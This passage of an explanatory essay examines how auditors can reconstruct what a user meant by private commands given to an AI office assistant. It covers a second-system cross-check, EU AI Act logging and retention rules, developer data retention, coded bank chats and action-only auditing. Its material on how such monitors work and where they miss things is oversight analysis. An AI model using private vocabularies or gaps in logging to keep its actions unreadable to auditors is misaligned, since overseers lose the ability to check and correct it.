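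Freestone's example of an everyday order is a request to book a flight to Melbourne "next Wednesday, some time around 7". The agent has to guess which Wednesday, whether 7 is morning or evening, and how far from 7 is acceptable. Disasters such as the charge of the Light Brigade, in which vague orders sent cavalry to the wrong place, have taught armies to use standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, and readback. Freestone thinks these measures reduce ambiguity but never remove it. He recommends restricting language models to low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, and barring AI agents from issuing orders or communicating with each other. He also wants the Army to freeze models when it deploys them, and to restrict even their memory within a session until it has better ways to audit that memory.

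The paper presents an argument but no experiment, and it probably underestimates how much a system can clear up by asking a question. But its advice on memory fits the Hartley case well, where a note the auditor might never have thought to look for changed the effect of a familiar word.

But an unambiguous order isn't necessarily readable to outsiders. Freestone's list of military methods includes brevity codes, short words with an agreed meaning, which can baffle anyone who hasn't learned them. "Velm" could be equally precise. If it always means "archive the open file", the assistant will never misunderstand it, but an auditor without the glossary still won't be able to read it. A military code differs from the user's eight words in that the organisation keeps the official list.

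His strictest remedy is to force users to fill in structured forms. He acknowledges that this takes away what people like about these systems, which is not having to learn a formal language. Attackers can also sometimes get past the forms.

### A second system with the same glossary

An auditor can give a second AI system the glossary, the user's commands and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and have it name the action it would take for each command without carrying it out. Software then compares those choices with what the office assistant did.

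In the Hartley case, the second system would read "velm = archive the open file" and choose the ordinary archive, whereas the office assistant used the restricted one. This disagreement would lead the auditor to look for another instruction and find the note of 9 March. The check can therefore expose a gap in a glossary as well as a fault in an assistant, but somebody has to work out which one caused the disagreement.

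Agreement between the systems is weaker evidence. If both run on the same model, they may share a misreading, so a model from another company makes a better checker. Even then, agreement can't reveal a purpose that the user left out of the glossary.

False alarms are the main practical drawback. Suppose the assistant gets 10 commands wrong out of 10,000, and the second system catches 9 of them. If it also flags 2% of the correct ones, perhaps because it would have chosen a different but equally suitable folder, it raises about 200 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 23 is real. The company could reduce false alarms by flagging only serious differences, such as a deletion or a change of access. Looking inside the model could help with the few cases that remain.

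### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, though the Act doesn't mention private definitions. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. According to the law firm Cooley, high-risk systems include those used in employment decisions, education, law enforcement and credit. The rule would probably cover an assistant that rejected job applications when a manager typed "velm", but not one that only moved files.

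The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A log that records "velm" without its definition arguably doesn't make a system traceable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a similar argument about interactions between people and AI in general, but offers it as an interpretation, which courts don't have to accept.

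*Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. If finance doesn't miss the Hartley contract until October, a company that kept its March logs for only the minimum period will already have deleted them.

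These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

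### What the developer keeps

Auditors can't count on the model's developer to have a copy either. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic on them for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. This applied even to business customers whose traffic it had not previously stored, and many customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms found it hard to use the models under their privacy rules, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. By September, after talks with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic had dropped the requirement.

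*Covered Models* sets out Anthropic's compromise terms, which cover Claude Fable 5.2 as of November 2026. Anthropic still keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, then deletes them unless it needs them for a safety investigation or legal reasons. Eligible customers can choose no retention until they are able to hold the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that, for its other models, the company doesn't keep conversations by default when customers connect their own software to Claude. Notes saved with Claude's memory tool are stored on the customer's side. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years, but they are unlikely to flag a routine order to archive a contract.

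Even a 30-day copy would include the definition of "velm" if the office software inserted it into the prompt, but by late April the copy from March would normally be gone. Months later, only the company that uses the assistant is likely to have the full record. That suits a company investigating one of its employees, but it is awkward for an outside auditor investigating the company.

### Traders who wrote in code

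Banks dealt with private vocabularies in recorded messages long before people gave orders to AI assistants. In November 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion for failings in their currency trading. It found that traders at rival banks had shared confidential client information in chat rooms, using code names to avoid identifying the clients. In 2015, the US Department of Justice said that members of one chat room, who called themselves "The Cartel", had used coded language to manipulate exchange rates between December 2007 and January 2013.

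The banks had the traders' messages, but the chats still went on for five years. Saving a log is evidently not enough if nobody reads it with the right question in mind. Once investigators knew which traders and days to look at, they could compare the messages with the trades.

Even a witness who knew the slang didn't settle what the messages proved. When three members of the chat room stood trial in New York in 2018, prosecutors had the chats, matching trades and testimony from a former member, but the jury acquitted all three. The verdict came without reasons, so we can't say whether the jury doubted the meaning of the words or something else.

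Tighter monitoring also gives people a reason to switch to unmonitored channels. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined 16 financial firms more than $1.1 billion in total for failing to preserve business messages that staff had sent on personal devices. An employee who finds the office assistant too closely watched could similarly paste the contract into a personal AI account. The bankers' slang was mostly English and investigators could ask several people what it meant, but only one person knows what "velm" means.

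### Could an auditor ignore the words?

Auditors could avoid some of this trouble by judging only what the assistant did. They can learn far more from records of actions than from the same amount of unexplained text, and they don't intrude on anyone's privacy if they don't read messages. If a rule forbids deleting signed contracts, deleting one breaks the rule regardless of which word triggered the deletion.

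The proposal works less well when whether an action is allowed depends on who ordered it. A server can check whether the sales manager has permission to move files, but not whether they ordered this move. If the assistant restricted access to the contract, the company needs to correct the assistant if it misread a note, but talk to the user if they ordered the restriction. The action is the same either way, so the auditor needs the order to know which happened.

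Other rules depend on intention. US law forbids spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, so a single cancelled order doesn't prove spoofing. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under this rule. The pattern of his trades and the testimony of the programmer who built his trading software were both important evidence. The programmer told the jury what instructions he had received and described the large orders as working like a decoy. If Coscia had given those instructions to a machine in private code words, prosecutors would have had only the pattern of trades to show what he intended.

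Sometimes the only evidence of a problem is in the conversation itself. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* gives the example of Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024. A log of the chatbot's actions on bookings and payments would have shown nothing wrong.

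Judging actions alone works for rules that forbid an outcome whatever the reason. A company could check most routine commands this way and read their wording only when a question of authority or intention comes up, provided it has kept a record of that wording.

### Privacy, time and unusual speech

A full record is more intrusive than a log of commands, because people tell an assistant about their lives to get better help. The note next to "velm = archive the open file" might record that the user is at the hospital on Thursdays. Freestone describes the general problem as a paradox of personalisation, in which a system has to hold more private data to understand its user better.

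It is safer to save all the notes the software inserted into that conversation, encrypt them, and let an auditor open them only for a specific investigation. Saving only the notes that seem relevant would protect the user, but it could omit the note about Hartley files, which explained everything without mentioning "velm". The company can also log each time someone opens the notes, as Anthropic said it would do for the data it keeps. Employees still have to trust the company not to invent investigations, and some will reasonably decide to tell the assistant less.

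The time lost depends mostly on how often the assistant asks for confirmation. If typing "velm" instead of "archive this file" saves three seconds, a user who gives 10,000 commands a year saves a little over eight hours. Confirming every command, at five seconds each, would take about fourteen hours, so the user would be better off typing the full phrase. They would also stop reading the confirmations. If the assistant asks only before it deletes something, sends it outside the company or changes who can open it, and this applies to one command in twenty, confirmations take about 42 minutes a year.

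Some people, though, rely on personal commands. Someone whose speech a standard recogniser can't follow may need a system that has learned their pronunciation, and someone who can produce only a few distinct sounds may use one of them to mean "call my carer". Google's Project Relate, an app for people with non-standard speech, asks each user to record phrases so that it can learn how that person speaks. A rule that allows only approved words would shut these people out. Mu and Sarkar's experiment isn't evidence against this, because its players were all young graduates who typed.

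Restating the order suits these users better than a restricted vocabulary, since they can keep their own sounds while the record contains a plain sentence. But each confirmation may take them half a minute, compared with a second for a colleague, and recordings of their voice can reveal a medical condition. They should be able to choose which actions need a confirmation and how to give it, for instance with a single key press. The company could then delete the recording early and keep the plain sentence, but an auditor who later doubted that sentence could not check it against what the user said.
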